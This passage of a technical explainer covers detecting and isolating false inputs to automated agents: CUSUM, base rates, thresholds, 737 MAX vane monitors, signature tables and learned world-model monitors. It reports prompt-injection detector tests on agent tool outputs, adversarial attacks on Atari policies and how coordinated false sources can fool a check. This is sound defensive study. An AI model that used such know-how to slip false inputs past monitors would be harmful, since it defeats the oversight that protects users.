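| 0.5 | 190 | 38 |
| 1 | 52 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

CUSUM detects small shifts much faster than the single-step test, but the single-step test is slightly faster for large ones. SAS's software manual *XCHART Statement* likewise recommends CUSUM for shifts of 0.5 to 2 standard deviations. A designer can run both tests on the same residual, but their false alarms add up, so each needs a somewhat higher threshold.

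CUSUM helps little when a fault barely changes the residual. In the water-level example, a sensor drifting by 0.1 units per step shifted the residual by only a tenth of its standard deviation, because the filter followed the drift. The CUSUM in the table would take about 350 steps on average to raise an alarm, and by then the sensor would read about 35 units too high. That delay is not much shorter than the average of 465 steps between false alarms.

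CUSUM also needs a series of comparable residuals. A robot's range sensor provides a new residual many times a second, but a software agent may query a particular table only once and act on the answer immediately, which leaves only one residual to check.

### From flagged inputs to interrupted tasks

An agent that makes many tool calls gives the check many chances to raise a false alarm. If each sound input has a probability $A$ of triggering one, and the alarms are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in $n$ inputs is

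$$1 - (1 - A)^n.$$

If the check flags 1% of sound inputs, a task with 40 calls has a 33% chance of being interrupted by a false alarm. To interrupt only 1% of such tasks, the check could flag no more than about one sound input in 4,000.

Tests of another kind of detector show the same effect. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen text classifiers that screen tool outputs for prompt injection. Their false alarms interrupt tasks in the same way. Liu collected 339 harmless outputs by running the correct tool calls, with no attack present, for 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking jobs. Liu counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its outputs, since the system would then either drop the output or stop and ask a person.

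A detector called Wolf Defender flagged 0.9% of the outputs, which blocked 3.1% of the tasks. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the outputs and blocked 69.1% of the tasks. With an average of 3.5 outputs per task, the formula predicts 3.1% and 71%. These tasks were short, and at the same 0.9% per output, about 30% of tasks with 40 calls would have at least one false alarm.

The formula overestimates interruptions when false alarms cluster in the same tasks. PIGuard, another detector, flagged almost as many outputs as ProtectAI v2 (29.5%) but blocked only 59.8% of the tasks. A designer should therefore measure both the share of outputs flagged and the share of tasks blocked.

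Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms can cause a detector to miss more corrupt inputs than it does with Gaussian noise. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught nearly three quarters of the injected outputs in one AgentDojo test but also flagged 20% of the harmless ones. When Liu raised the threshold until only 1% of harmless outputs triggered an alarm, PIGuard caught 2.1% of the injections. Some harmless outputs scored as high as real attacks. For example, a message confirming a password change received the maximum score of 1.00. When the scores of sound and corrupt inputs overlap this much, no threshold will separate them, and the designer needs a better way to score inputs.

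### When corrupt inputs are rare

When corrupt inputs are rare, most of a check's alarms can be false even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose that 1 input in 10,000 is corrupt, and that the check catches 95% of corrupt inputs and flags 1% of sound ones. Out of a million inputs, 100 are corrupt, and 95 of those trigger an alarm. The other 999,900 inputs are sound, but 9,999 of them also trigger an alarm. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are true.

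The general formula is Bayes' theorem. If $p$ is the share of inputs that are corrupt, $D$ the share of corrupt inputs that the check catches and $A$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{corrupt} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{pD}{pD + (1-p)A}.$$

People tend to overlook $p$ when they judge how much an alarm means, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the formula to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The example is a small office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two attempted break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records, so only 1 record in 50,000 relates to an attack.

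Even if the software catches every break-in, it must raise no more than about one false alarm per 100,000 sound items for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At one false alarm per 1,000, about 2% are true. The detection rate matters much less. Lowering it from 100% to 70%, at one false alarm per 100,000, reduces the share of true alarms from 67% to 58%.

These figures matter because people stop responding to an alarm that is usually wrong. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security but cites studies of control rooms in power stations and factories. Those studies suggest that most operators would have lost all faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false. *Finite sample guarantees for quantile estimation* (Umsonst, Ruths and Sandberg, 2021) cites a survey that included 460 anaesthetists who had deliberately switched off an alarm device, 68.2% of whom gave too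 many false alarms as a reason. An agent that stops for every false alarm also loses time or fails tasks, even though software doesn't lose patience as people do.

One way to raise the share of true alarms is to set a stricter threshold. In the example with 1 corrupt input in 10,000, half the alarms would be true if the check flagged only one sound input in about 10,500. With two Gaussian measurements, that requires a threshold of 18.5. A fault would then have to shift the residual by nearly 6 standard units for the check to catch it 95% of the time.

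The other way is to run a second check on the inputs that the first one flags. If the second check has the same error rates and its errors are unrelated to the first's, it keeps about 90 of the 95 true alarms and 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms are true.

### Thresholds when the noise isn't Gaussian

Very low false-alarm rates depend on how often extreme noise occurs, and a Gaussian model of that can be very inaccurate. For a single sensor with Gaussian noise, a threshold of 4.42 standard deviations gives one false alarm per 100,000 readings. If the noise instead follows an exponential distribution, which has a long tail on one side, the same threshold gives one per 225 readings.

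Adding up residuals reduces the problem, because sums of many independent errors are closer to Gaussian than the errors themselves. SigmaXL, a maker of statistics software, simulated a CUSUM designed to raise one false alarm per 370 steps. With noise as skewed as the exponential distribution, it raised one per 161 steps, while a single-step test designed for the same rate would raise one per 55.

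The designer can avoid assuming any particular shape by setting the threshold from recorded data. This involves running the check on $N$ sound inputs, sorting the scores from smallest to largest and using the $j$-th score as the threshold. Umsonst and colleagues use the fact that, if the scores are independent and come from one continuous distribution, the expected false-alarm rate is

$$1 - \frac{j}{N+1},$$

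whatever the distribution looks like. With 999 recorded scores, using the 990th gives an expected rate of 1%. The actual rate will vary from one recording to another, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points.

Low false alarm rates require a lot of data. For an expected rate of one false alarm per 100,000 inputs, the designer needs scores from at least 99,999 sound inputs, and the threshold is the largest of those scores. A threshold set from a different recording could easily give a rate twice as high.

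Umsonst and colleagues calculate how many scores are needed to set a threshold with a given precision. Their most efficient formula requires 2,180 scores for 95% confidence that a threshold meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate will give between 4% and 6%. They tested this by setting 1,000 thresholds from simulated data. The false-alarm rate was outside that range for 4.2% of thresholds with chi-squared scores and 2.4% with scores from a distribution with extremely large outliers.

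The guarantee failed when successive scores depended on one another. In a CUSUM, each total contains most of the previous one, so 2,180 consecutive totals hold much less information than 2,180 independent scores. In that test, 34.1% of the thresholds fell outside the range. The remedy was to record for longer and pick scores from the recording at random, so that few came from neighbouring steps.

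Umsonst and colleagues tried this on a laboratory device with two heaters kept at 40 °C, recorded for just over four hours. At each of nine target rates, at most 4.77% of the thresholds missed the target by more than one percentage point. They set and tested the thresholds on different parts of the same recording, with the heaters running steadily throughout, so the result doesn't show that a threshold will still be right after conditions change. Their method also doesn't cover a CUSUM that resets after each alarm, because its totals depend on the threshold.

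Conformal prediction, a family of machine-learning methods for attaching error guarantees to predictions, uses the same ranking rule. In its common "split" form, the designer keeps some sound data out of training, calculates the model's residuals on it and sets the threshold from their ranking. The guarantee holds for any model, even a poor neural network, as long as new sound inputs resemble the held-out ones. But it covers only the average false-alarm rate, so a check with a 1% rate overall might flag almost no sound inputs in common situations and 20% of them in a rare one.

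Another approach compares a batch of recent residuals with a batch from normal operation. *High-Confidence Attack Detection via Wasserstein-Metric Computations* (Li and Martínez, 2020) measures the difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the residuals in one batch would have to move to match the distribution of the other. If every residual shifts by 2 units, the distance is 2.

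Even two sound batches will differ by chance. Li and Martínez therefore set the threshold to the sum of two margins, one for the chance error in the normal batch and one for the error in the recent batch. A mathematical bound gives each margin for any "light-tailed" noise, a class that includes Gaussian and exponential noise but excludes distributions with very frequent extreme values. In a simulation with 1,000 normal residuals and a window of the latest 100, they aimed for a false-alarm rate of at most 5% and measured 3.68%. The bound was conservative, so the threshold was higher than necessary.

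This method can detect a change in the spread or shape of the residuals even when their average stays the same. It is poor at catching a single false input, because each residual is only one of a hundred in the window. An isolated error of 5 units would add at most about 0.05 to the distance, which is below the threshold of 0.158 used in the simulation.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

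So far the operator has chosen the false-alarm rate and accepted whatever detection rate comes with it. If the operator can put a price on both kinds of error, the threshold follows from the prices. Let $C_F$ be the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of acting on a corrupt input, and suppose that an alarm prevents the harm completely. Raising an alarm is worthwhile when the expected cost of ignoring the input is higher than the expected cost of a false alarm, which means when

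$$P(\text{corrupt} \mid \text{input}) > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}.$$

If a false alarm costs \$1 of someone's time and a miss costs \$1,000, the agent should stop whenever the probability of corruption exceeds about 0.1%. An alarm that is correct 0.94% of the time is then well worth investigating. If a false alarm costs \$20, the threshold rises to about 2%, and the same alarm isn't worth raising.

The best threshold also depends on how large the errors are. The table shows costs for a million inputs, again using the two-measurement test. One input in 10,000 is corrupt, and each corrupt input shifts the residual by 5 standard units. With no check, the 100 corrupt inputs would cost \$100,000.

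| Threshold | False alarms per sound input | Corrupt inputs caught | Total cost if a false alarm costs \$1 | Total cost if a false alarm costs \$20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.21 | 1 in 100 | 98% | \$11,800 | \$201,800 |
| 13.82 | 1 in 1,000 | 92% | \$9,100 | \$28,100 |
| 18.42 | 1 in 10,000 | 79% | \$20,800 | \$22,700 |
| 23.03 | 1 in 100,000 | 62% | \$38,100 | \$38,300 |

Of these four thresholds, the cheapest is 13.82 when a false alarm costs \$1 and 18.42 when it costs \$20. A threshold of 9.21 catches nearly every corrupt input, but at \$20 per false alarm it costs twice as much as having no check.

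The share of corrupt inputs is usually the hardest number to find. An operator may have years of data on broken sensors but none on attacks. In that case, the operator can repeat the calculation with a range of plausible values. If corruption were ten times rarer in this example and a false alarm cost \$20, a threshold of 13.82 would cost about \$20,800 per million inputs, more than twice the \$10,000 lost with no check. A threshold of 18.42 would cost about \$4,100.

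*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to stopping at every alarm or ignoring them all. It describes both as bad policies when attackers are rare, since stopping every time is expensive and ignoring every alarm makes the detector useless.

An agent can also use different thresholds for different actions, because the harm from a miss depends on what the agent does with the input. A wrong account balance does little harm in a draft that a person will read, but it can be expensive if the agent is about to make a payment. If a false alarm costs \$1, the agent should stop a \$10,000 payment when the probability of corruption is as low as 0.01%. It should stop work on a draft only when the probability exceeds 9%, if an error in the draft would cost \$10 to correct.

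## Finding which input is wrong

Detecting a false input takes less redundancy than isolating it. When two sources disagree, as the two thermometers did, an agent can tell that there is an error but not which source is wrong. To isolate the false input, it needs a third source or a model that predicts how each source should behave on its own.

### Two sensors that disagree

The Boeing 737 MAX has a vane on each side of its nose that measures the angle of attack, the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. In the original design, false readings from just one vane could activate MCAS, a flight-control function that pushes the nose down. This contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

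According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), the revised software ignores both vanes and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, because the comparison can't show which one is right. Boeing based the limit on the sensors' tolerances and on brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the aircraft. The pilots see a message that the vanes disagree only if the gap exceeds 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, so a lasting gap of 7 degrees would turn MCAS off and light a warning lamp without displaying that message.

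The software can isolate one type of fault with only two vanes. If a vane's electrical circuit breaks, the unit that processes its signal marks the reading as invalid, and MCAS continues with the other vane. But a bent or miscalibrated vane has a working circuit, so the unit still marks its false reading as valid.

When the vanes differ by 5.5 degrees or less, the software takes the middle of three numbers: the two current readings and its own previous result. This reduces the effect of a reading that oscillates slightly, but the previous result comes from the same two vanes. Suppose both vanes read 4 degrees, and the left one then sticks there while the true angle rises to 9. The readings are now 4 and 9 and the previous result is 4, so the middle number is 4 and the software keeps using the false reading.

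Boeing has since added a model of how a working vane behaves. Its *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five monitors that check each vane in particular situations. At take-off, for example, a vane should swing briefly to a high angle, then read near zero once the aircraft has gained enough speed. A bird strike can knock a vane to a very high angle and cut the current that keeps it free of ice. The monitors test each vane separately, so the pilots' display can show whether the left or the right one has failed.

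Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records from the 737 MAX and its predecessor and concluded that the monitors would have caught every vane failure in those records. This is encouraging evidence about the kinds of failure that have already occurred, but Boeing doesn't report how many false alarms the monitors would have raised on the other flights.

The European regulator originally wanted a third sensor. According to Aviation Week's *Enhanced Angle-Of-Attack System Set For 737-10 Flight Tests*, the regulator agreed to let the aircraft return to service after Boeing promised a "synthetic" sensor that would draw on other data. FlightGlobal reports that the regulator considers the new design more robust even with two vanes, but accepts that the aircraft may lose some automatic trim functions. Under US law, every 737 MAX must have this system or an equivalent three years after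 the 737-10 is certified, according to the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025). The FAA certified the 737-10 in October 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*).

### Signature tables

With three sources of one quantity, a, b and c, an agent can isolate a single fault by subtraction. It computes the residuals a − b, b − c and a − c. If a reads 26 and the others read 20, the residuals are 6, 0 and 6. Only a − b and a − c raise an alarm, so the fault is in a.

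| False source | a − b | b − c | a − c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | alarm | no alarm | alarm |
| b | alarm | alarm | no alarm |
| c | no alarm | alarm | alarm |

Engineers call these structured residuals because the designer chooses which inputs affect which residual. Each row of the table is a fault's signature, and the agent isolates a fault by looking for the row that matches its alarms.

The third residual, a − c, is the sum of the other two, but it helps the agent notice a missed alarm. With only a − b and b − c, a fault in b should trigger both. If b − c stays just below the threshold, the remaining alarm is the signature of a fault in a, and the agent may reject the wrong source. With all three residuals, a lone alarm from a − b matches no row, so the agent can infer that it probably missed an alarm and that the suspects are a and b.

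Isolating a fault also requires a larger error than detecting it. Suppose the three sources have equal Gaussian noise, the threshold is three standard deviations of the residual, and the error in a is exactly as large as the threshold. The residuals a − b and a − c then each raise an alarm half the time. They tend to do so together because both contain a's noise. Both raise an alarm in about a third of cases, only one does in another third, and neither does in the rest. The check therefore detects the fault in about two thirds of cases but isolates it in only one third.

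The table assumes that only one source is wrong. If a and b are both 6 too high, a − b is zero and the other two residuals are 6, which is the pattern the table lists for a fault in c, even though c is the only correct source. The sizes of the residuals don't distinguish the two cases, because they would be the same if c were 6 too low.

Chow's matrix notation shows why. Since the weights $W$ cancel the true state, the residuals depend only on the errors $e$ in the inputs:

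$$r = We, \qquad W = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Each column of $W$ is the effect of an error in one source. The first two columns sum to the negative of the third, so equal errors in a and b have the same effect as an error of the same size and opposite sign in c.

If a and b are wrong by different amounts, say 6 and 10, all three residuals trigger an alarm. The agent can tell that at least two sources are wrong, because otherwise two of them would agree, but it can't tell which two. Independent accidents rarely produce equal errors, but an attacker who controls two sources can easily produce them, and so can a shared cause, such as heat affecting both instruments.

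### Banks of observers

When the sources measure different things and the system changes over time, engineers can replace the subtractions with observers, which are self-correcting copies of the model. A bank of observers is a set running in parallel, each using a different selection of inputs.

In one design, usually credited to the control engineer Robert Clark, each observer uses a single sensor and predicts what the others should read. If a sensor gives false readings, only its own observer's estimate is spoiled, and that estimate stands out from the rest. This works only if each sensor provides enough information to reconstruct the whole state. In the design associated with Paul Frank, each observer uses every sensor but one. When a sensor fails, the observer that doesn't use it continues to have small residuals, while the others' residuals should grow.

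Consider a robot driving along a corridor. A radio beacon gives its position, a laser gives its distance from the end wall, and a speedometer gives its speed. Clark's design doesn't work here because a speedometer alone can't reveal where the robot is. Frank's design needs three observers:

| Observer ignores | Speedometer reads 1 m/s too fast | Laser has always read 5 m too far |
|---|---|---|
| Beacon | large residual | small residual |
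| Laser | large residual | small residual |
| Speedometer | small residual | large residual |

The bank isolates the speedometer fault but not the laser fault. With the laser fault, the observer that ignores the beacon estimates the robot's speed correctly but its position wrongly by 5 metres, and these estimates agree perfectly with both of the sensors it uses. The agent can conclude only that either the beacon or the laser is wrong.

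If the laser error begins suddenly during the drive, the agent can isolate it only from the residuals just after it begins. The laser's position reading jumps by 5 metres in a single step while the speedometer shows ordinary motion, so the observer that combines them has a large residual. That residual fades as the observer adjusts to the false position. The agent should therefore record which observers raised an alarm first rather than rely only on current residuals.

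A bank also becomes impractical if several inputs may be false at once. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that a single observer can detect every detectable attack if the model is exact and the starting state is known. But their method needs a separate residual filter for every set of suspect inputs to identify which ones the attacker controls. With 20 inputs, checking each one alone takes 20 filters, and checking every set of three takes 1,140. With 100 inputs, checking every set of five takes about 75 million. They also proved that the general identification problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

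### How many false sources an agent can correct

Pasqualetti and colleagues say that a monitor detects an attack if it reports that one is taking place, and identifies the attack if it lists exactly the components under attack. An attack is unidentifiable if attacking a different set of components, no larger than the true one, could have produced the same readings.

An unidentifiable attack on $k$ components exists exactly when an undetectable attack on at most $2k$ components exists. If two different attacks, each on $k$ components, produce the same readings from different starting conditions, subtracting one from the other gives an attack on at most $2k$ components whose effects look like normal operation.

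When an agent has $p$ independent copies of the same measurement, an error can go undetected only if all the copies are wrong by the same amount. The agent can therefore detect up to $p-1$ false copies, but it can correct $s$ false copies only if $p > 2s$.

| Independent copies | False copies the agent can always detect | False copies it can always correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
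| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 6 | 3 |

A fourth copy doesn't increase the number of wrong copies the agent can correct. If two copies read 20 and the other two read 26, either pair could be wrong.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, extended the rule to sensors that measure different quantities in a changing system. In the notation used earlier, $A$ describes how the state evolves and $C$ what the sensors measure. Let $z$ be the difference between two possible states. It appears in the readings as $Cz$ at the first step, $CAz$ at the next, and so on. Writing $\operatorname{supp}$ for the set of sensors with a nonzero entry, an agent can correct $s$ false sensors from $T$ steps of data if and only if

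$$\left|\operatorname{supp}(Cz)\cup\operatorname{supp}(CAz)\cup\dots\cup\operatorname{supp}(CA^{T-1}z)\right| > 2s$$

for every $z$ other than zero. In words, any two states must eventually produce different readings in more than $2s$ sensors. If they differ in only $2s$, an attacker can falsify half of those sensors to match the wrong state. The readings are then evenly split, and the agent can't tell which half is false.

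The robot fails this test. Two positions 5 metres apart give different beacon and laser readings but the same speedometer reading. That is a difference in only two sensors, and correcting one false sensor requires a difference in at least three. Replacing the speedometer with another position sensor would solve the problem. Positions 5 metres apart would then give different readings on all three sensors, and so would two different speeds after one step.

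Fawzi and colleagues also proved that almost all linear systems with $p$ sensors reach the highest possible number of correctable sensors, which is the largest whole number below $p/2$. They reach it within $n$ steps, where $n$ is the number of state variables, and collecting more data after that never raises it. But "almost all" refers to matrices with arbitrary entries, and the matrices of real systems often contain exact zeros because, for example, a speedometer doesn't respond to position. A designer therefore can't assume that three sensors are enough to correct one.

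The theorem assumes that the model is linear and exact, that the readings contain no noise, and that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. The false readings can have any value. With noise, an agent may be unable to isolate small errors even when it has enough sensors. Checking the condition also takes a lot of computation, because the straightforward method tests every subset of sensors, and 30 sensors have more than a billion subsets.

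Even when correction is possible, the agent must still find the false sensors. The most reliable method is to find the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the data, but this is NP-hard too. Fawzi and colleagues therefore propose an easier calculation, which finds the state that minimises the total size of the mismatches instead of the number of mismatched sensors. For several copies of one measurement, the result is the median, so readings of 20, 20 and 26 give 20.

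The shortcut can fail when one sensor has much more weight than the others. Suppose two thermometers report whole degrees and a third reports tenths of a degree. The true temperature is 20 degrees, but the third thermometer reads 260 instead of 200. An estimate of 20 degrees gives a total mismatch of 60, whereas an estimate of 26 gives 6 + 6 + 0 = 12, so minimizing the mismatch gives the false value. Converting all the readings to the same unit fixes this example.

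The shortcut is less reliable when an attacker interferes with the process instead of the sensors. Pasqualetti and colleagues constructed a network in which a constant disturbance of size 1 at one point has the same effect on the sensors as three disturbances elsewhere, each smaller than 1/3. A method that minimises total size selects the three small disturbances, even though the true cause is the single larger one.

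### When two tools share a source

The sources counted in these limits must be independent, and an agent's tools may be less independent than they look. Suppose a dashboard and a direct database query both tell an agent that a product sold 150 units last week, while a calculation from the warehouse's stock records gives 120. A majority vote would favour 150, and the signature table would identify the warehouse records as the faulty input. But if the dashboard and the query read the same database, one wrong record there would explain both figures. The agent then has only two independent sources, and it can't tell from their disagreement which one is wrong.

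Comparing the two tools still has some value, because a difference between them would reveal a bug in the dashboard or the query.

The revised 737 MAX has a similar comparison. Its two flight-control computers check each other's commands to the horizontal stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS moves. The FAA explains that the standby computer switches to the same input data as the active one for this check. The comparison can therefore catch a faulty computer, but a false vane reading would lead both computers to the same wrong command. Using the same data also prevents alarms caused only by differences between the inputs. Such differences had set off a warning light during development flights.

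### Drawing up the table for an agent with several tools

A designer can build a signature table for an agent's tools as follows:

1. List the inputs that affect the decision, and trace each one back to the place where someone or something first recorded it.
2. Give each original record its own row. Add a row for every tool that could change the value on its way to the agent.
3. Write down the relations that should hold among the inputs, and give each residual a column. Where two relations share an input, combine them into a third relation that leaves it out.
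4. For each row, work out which residuals would change if only that item were wrong. Leave a cell blank if the error would cancel out.
5. Look for blank rows, which no residual can check, and for identical rows, which the alarm pattern can't separate.
6. Combine the rows in pairs to find double faults that look like a single fault.

Suppose the agent in the sales example has to decide whether to reorder the product. It can estimate sales from the stock records, as opening stock plus deliveries minus closing stock, and from the payments received, by dividing them by the price. In the table, D is the dashboard figure, Q the query result, K the stock estimate and M the payment estimate.

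| What is wrong | D − Q | D − K | D − M | K − M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard software | alarm | alarm | alarm | |
| Query tool | alarm | | | |
| Sales database | | alarm | alarm | |
| Stock count | | alarm | | alarm |
| Delivery record | | alarm | | alarm |
| Payment record | | | alarm | alarm |
| Price list | | | alarm | alarm |

The shop started the week with 300 units, received 100 and finished with 280, so the stock estimate of sales is 120 units. Customers paid \$2,400 at \$20 each, which also gives 120. The dashboard and the query both report 150. The four residuals are 0, 30, 30 and 0, which is the signature of an error in the sales database. In practice, returns, theft and discounts would cause small differences, so the thresholds have to allow for them.

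Two pairs of rows are identical. The stock count and the delivery record affect the residuals only through their total, so neither the pattern of alarms nor the size of the residuals can show which one is wrong. The same is true of the payment record and the price list, because only their ratio enters the calculation.

Two faults that trigger the same alarms may still be separable. If an error in one input changes two residuals equally, while an error in another changes the second residual twice as much as the first, the ratio of the residuals shows which input is wrong. In a linear model, two single faults are inseparable only if their columns in $W$ are proportional.

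If the existing checks can't distinguish an error in one input from an error in another, the designer needs an additional relation that involves only one of the two inputs, or involves them in different proportions. In this example, the quantity delivered should match the quantity on the supplier's invoice. Checking this would raise an additional alarm if the delivery record were wrong, but not if the stock count were wrong. This works only if the warehouse staff counted the delivery themselves, because a number copied from the invoice would match it even if a different quantity arrived.

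Sometimes the agent doesn't need to know which input in the pair is wrong. If the alarms point to the stock count or the delivery record, the sales database and the payment estimate still agree on how many units the shop sold. The agent may be able to continue without the stock estimate, unless it also needs to know how many units are left.

A more serious weakness is that the pairwise comparison in step 6 can single out a correct input as wrong. If the stock and payment estimates are both 30 units too low, they agree with each other and differ from a correct database, which triggers the same alarms as a wrong database. An attacker who can alter both the warehouse and payment records could therefore make the agent reject the true sales figure. Computing more residuals from the same three estimates would not help. The agent would need at least five independent estimates to correct two false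 ones.

Finally, the designer can test the table by changing one value at a time in a copy of sound data and comparing the alarms with the expected row. A mismatch may reveal a dependency that the designer overlooked, such as a stock tool that calculates its closing count from the sales database. Boeing tested its vane monitors in a similar way, inserting simulated failures during test flights to see whether the pilots received the correct indication.

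## Checking the observations of robots and game-playing agents with learned models

A designer can write the relations in the sales example by hand, but an agent that plays a video game receives thousands of pixels at every step, too many to write an equation for each. Researchers therefore train neural networks to predict what a robot or game-playing agent should observe next, given its earlier observations and its actions.

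### Comparing actions instead of pixels

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017) presented an early example in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*. They wanted to protect agents playing five Atari games (Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man) from adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes calculated to alter a neural network's output. No pixel changed by more than 0.003 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is less than the step between neighbouring shades in an ordinary 256-level greyscale image.

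The check works as follows:

1. A frame predictor takes the last few frames and the agent's last few actions, and predicts the current frame $\hat{x}$.
2. The agent's policy, the network that chooses its actions, runs once on the frame it received, $x$, and once on the predicted frame. Each run gives a probability $\pi$ for every possible action.
3. The check adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

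$$\sum_a \left|\pi(a \mid x) - \pi(a \mid \hat{x})\right| > \tau.$$

Suppose a game has three actions. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 for the predicted frame but 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05 for the received one. The distance is $0.8 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.6$, close to the maximum of 2.

Comparing the frames pixel by pixel would probably miss this attack. Each frame has 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixels, and changing all of them by 0.003 gives a total squared difference of about 0.06. If the predictor draws one digit of the score wrongly, leaving ten pixels off by 0.5, the squared difference is 2.5, about 40 times as large. The wrong digit has little effect on the best move, but the attacker chose the tiny changes for their effect on the move. Comparing actions weights each error by how much it changes the agent's decision.

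The disadvantage is that a false frame passes the check if it doesn't affect the current action. That is mostly harmless for an agent that reacts only to the last few frames, but an agent with a long memory could store the false information and act on it later.

Lin and colleagues trained a predictor for each game on a million frames. They tested the check against three methods of creating adversarial examples, attacking each step with 50% probability. The attacker knew everything about the policy but did not know about the check. In all five games, the check compared favourably with three detectors that examine one image at a time. It also worked when 200 frames in a row were attacked, even though the predictor was then working from falsified frames. This is probably because the attacker had designed the changes to fool the policy, and they had little effect on the predictor.

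Half of all steps in the test were attacked, so a larger share of alarms would be false in normal use, where attacks are rarer. However, Lin and colleagues made the test harder by counting only attacks that changed the agent's action, since including failed attempts could have inflated the results.

In Pong, they saved copies of the predictor at six stages of its training and found that the more accurate copies were better detectors. They also let the agent act on the predicted frame after an alarm. They considered the method suitable for games and controlled laboratory settings, but not yet for the open world, where scenes vary too much to predict accurately.

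### Prediction error in running robots

Some agents already have a world model, because they learned one during training and practised inside it. Developers usually discard the model afterwards. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, kept it running to monitor the agent. They used DreamerV3, a learning algorithm whose world model can predict many steps ahead. At each step $t$ the model predicts the next 16 observations, and once those steps have passed, the monitor calculates the average error:

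$$e_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} \left|\hat{x}_{t+i} - x_{t+i}\right|.$$

This average responds gradually to a sudden event. The first unexpected observation is only one of the 16 in the latest average, so the average takes 16 steps to consist entirely of observations made after the event.

In one simulation, a walking figure moved normally for 500 steps, then fell to its knees when the experimenters increased gravity by 50%. The error rose with each fall. In a physical test, a 600-gram quadcopter was flying around a square when someone hit it with a broomstick. The error peaked clearly, then returned to its earlier level.

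A third experiment shows how hard it can be to choose a threshold. A simulated robot arm picked up a ball and held it at a target. When the experimenters tripled the elbow joint's gear ratio, the smoothed error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0. But it had reached about 1.5 earlier in the run, while the healthy arm was fetching the ball. A fixed threshold low enough to catch the faulty elbow would therefore have raised a false alarm during the fetch. The designer could set a separate threshold for each phase of the task, or divide each error by its usual size in that phase.

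When Domberg and Schildbach averaged the error over all the observed variables, some changes could not be distinguished from noise, though they were often still visible in individual variables. The faulty elbow, for example, mainly affected the elbow's rotation speed and the readings connected with the ball. In an average over 40 variables, an error of 4 units in one of them adds only 0.1.

The experimenters changed the world or the robot's body in these tests, so the sensor readings were correct. But the monitor can also reveal false inputs. When they moved the quadcopter's controller from simulation to the real vehicle, large prediction errors helped them find flipped coordinate axes. The size of the error doesn't indicate what kind of problem has occurred or how dangerous it is. They suggest, for example, that a car's monitor should give more weight to sideways errors than to errors along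 the road, because the car can't directly correct its sideways position.

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a two-armed robot handling cables in a data centre under a technician's remote control. The most common failure was a dropped cable. Predicting camera images takes a large network, so the researchers used an existing NVIDIA network to compress each image into a smaller set of numbers, called a latent representation. Their world model predicts these numbers and has fewer than 600,000 trainable parameters.

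For each number, the model predicts an average and a standard deviation. The monitor can use as its score either the prediction error or the model's uncertainty, which is the average of the predicted standard deviations. The researchers set a threshold for each score using seven recordings of successful work, then tested it on seven other successful recordings and nine failures. They repeated this with 32 random splits of the successful recordings.

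| Score | Failures flagged | Successful recordings flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 95.1% | 12.1% | 92.0% |
| Prediction error | 87.5% | 11.7% | 87.9% |

The false-alarm rate of about 12% per recording is high, but it can't be much lower with only seven recordings. The ranking rule for thresholds gives an expected false-alarm rate of one in eight, or 12.5%, when the threshold is the highest of seven scores.

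Ward and colleagues suggest that uncertainty did better because a single prediction can be right by chance even in an unfamiliar situation. However, the model calculates its uncertainty before the next input arrives, so a high value indicates that recent events were unusual, not that the new input is false. Uncertainty rose sharply before the robot dropped a cable, which could give an operator time to react. It also rose during abandoned attempts to grasp a cable, which were rare in the training data but not failures.

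### Steady and periodic drift

Dropped cables and broomsticks cause sudden errors. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, studied sensors that become wrong gradually. The agents controlled four simulated bodies: Ant, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and the one-legged Hopper. A neural network predicted each observation from the previous one and the agent's action. After 300 normal steps, Hong added a growing error to the velocity readings for up to 700 more. With steady drift, the offset after $t$ steps was

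$$g(t) = \varepsilon t,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the drift per step.

Hong tested three families of detector. The first raises an alarm when the smoothed prediction error stays several standard deviations above normal for a set number of steps. The second responds when the error's variance over 50 steps is unusually high. The third compares recent unsmoothed errors with the 95th or 99th percentile of normal errors.

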